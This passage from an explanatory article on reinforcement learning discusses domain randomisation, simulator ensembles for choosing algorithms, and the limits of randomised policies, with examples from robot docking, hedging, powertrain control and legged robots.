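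| Volatility change that most favours redraws | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Case that most favours fixed volatility | 5.42 | 5.93 |

Ordinary tests on the two simulators barely distinguish the policies, even though one is 10% worse after an unfavourable change. Large changes are rare in both simulators, so they hardly affect the average score. A designer who is worried about large changes should test the policies on them separately.

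Mueller and colleagues then tested policies on S&P 100 share prices from 2016 to 2025, after fitting the volatility distribution to the previous ten years. For four of the ten contract types, the policies performed similarly, with fixed volatility slightly better. For the other six, the policy trained with redraws had the lowest risk. The ten results are not independent, because the test periods overlapped and each method had one trained policy per contract type.

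They restrict the principle to problems in which actions do not affect what the policy can learn. A robot in a new room should explore to reduce its uncertainty. The docking robot's designer could keep mass fixed within an episode, since the load does not change on the way, and let friction change occasionally along the corridor. Redrawing a parameter that is fixed in reality would make the policy discard useful information.

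### Choosing an algorithm with several simulators

A designer who builds a simulator from a small amount of data also has to decide which learning algorithm to use. The obvious approach is to fit one simulator and pick the algorithm that does best in it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, instead resample the data many times, fit a simulator $\hat M^{(i)}$ to each sample, and choose the algorithm $\pi$ with the highest average score:

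$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(\pi,\hat M^{(i)}\big).$$

They consider algorithms that keep learning after deployment. In their simplest case, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average rewards $\mu_1>\mu_2$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$. A number $\theta$ controls how much it explores. The regret, here the reward lost by not always choosing the better option, grows over $T$ choices roughly as

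$$T^{\,1-\theta/\sigma^2}\ \text{ if }\theta<\sigma^2,\qquad \frac{2\theta}{\mu_1-\mu_2}\log T\ \text{ if }\theta\ge\sigma^2.$$

Too little exploration is therefore much worse in the long run than too much. A single simulator fitted to 25 observations may underestimate the noise and favour a value of $\theta$ that is too small. A small $\theta$ scores badly in the ensemble's noisier simulators, which lowers its average score. In simulations, the ensemble led to more exploration, with lower and less variable regret. Guo and colleagues also report more reliable choices when they used ensembles to select reward designs for simulated robots.

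The analysis assumes that the data and the deployment come from the same environment and that the only problem is too little data. An ensemble does not help with an effect that all its members omit. Suppose the designer records the real docking robot braking from 2 m/s on a dry floor. The robot takes a metre to stop, and half of that is due to the delay. A simulator without a delay can match this only with a deceleration of 2 m/s² instead of the true 4 m/s². Every simulator in the ensemble would have roughly this wrong value, and more recordings at the same speed would make them agree more closely without correcting it.

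Recordings at another speed would reveal the error. The fitted simulators predict a stopping distance of 25 centimetres from 1 m/s, but the real robot needs 37.5. No single deceleration fits both speeds, so the designer can infer that the model is missing something.

### The objection that randomised policies are too cautious

Some engineers object that domain randomisation produces a policy that must cope with every setting and so performs worse in the conditions it usually meets, and that somebody still has to tune the ranges by hand. The experience of Jenelten and colleagues supports the second complaint. They spent several months adjusting the randomisation and the indoor course until the policy took few enough risks not to break the robot but enough to finish.

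Mueller and colleagues give an extreme example of the first complaint. An investor who wants the best worst-case result, and thinks that an asset's average return could be positive or negative, should never invest, even if a positive return is much more likely. This result depends on the worst-case objective, because a policy trained for average return would take the probabilities into account.

Incomplete learning probably explains part of the randomised policy's poor powertrain results. Its error was 66% higher than the conventional controller's at the nominal setting, which could reflect over-caution, but it also did worse on average over random settings from its own training range. A policy that had found the best average compromise should not do worse there than a controller designed for one setting, although the comparison is not exact because training also penalised control effort.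 If learning was incomplete, longer training might help as much as a narrower range.

One response is to measure the machine first and randomise only what remains uncertain. If the docking robot's delay could be anything from 0 to 0.5 seconds, its stopping distance at 2 m/s is uncertain by a metre. Timing the brakes might narrow the delay to between 0.23 and 0.27 seconds, which would cut that uncertainty to 8 centimetres. Methods such as BayesSim can infer ranges from recordings but, like the fitted simulators above, they can assign an effect the simulator omits to the wrong parameter. Ten real runs let Danesh and colleagues stop at a mass range of 3 kg either way, compared with the simulator's default of 5 kg.

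The hybrid powertrain controller offers another reply. The conventional part provides good performance at the nominal setting, so the policy only has to learn corrections. The designer can also limit the size of those corrections. The paper proves that the combined state $x$ of the machine and controller eventually satisfies

$$\lVert x\rVert\;\le\;C\,\big(c_w\bar w+c_u\bar u+c_\Delta\bar\Delta\big),$$

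up to an arbitrarily small margin. Here $\bar w$ is the largest outside input, $\bar u$ the largest correction the policy can make, and $\bar\Delta$ the largest mismatch between the real and nominal dynamics. The constants come from the design of the conventional controller. A smaller $\bar u$ gives a tighter guarantee but leaves the policy less room to help.

Omitted effects count towards $\bar\Delta$, so the guarantee covers them in principle, but nobody can calculate the size of an effect they have not thought of. Errors in parameters such as damping also cause a larger mismatch at higher speeds, so a fixed $\bar\Delta$ is valid only while the machine stays within its normal operating region.

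A third approach is to let the policy adapt during operation, so that it is cautious only until it has identified the setting. This works best for kinds of variation that occurred in training. A docking policy with memory, trained without delays, might respond to late braking as it would to a heavy load, and brake earlier next time. This would help, but the training does not guarantee that the policy will adapt this way.

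Sometimes people have to adapt the system between runs. Jenelten and colleagues tested a robot on a trail in April, and the trees along it grew new leaves between two of the test days. The share of the robot's path that its map marked as impassable rose from 3% to 12%, and the median distance before a fall on the lower trail dropped from 77 metres to 25. The researchers recorded new footage, retrained the network that recognises the trail and added a step that fills gaps in the map. Two weeks later the median was 74 metres.
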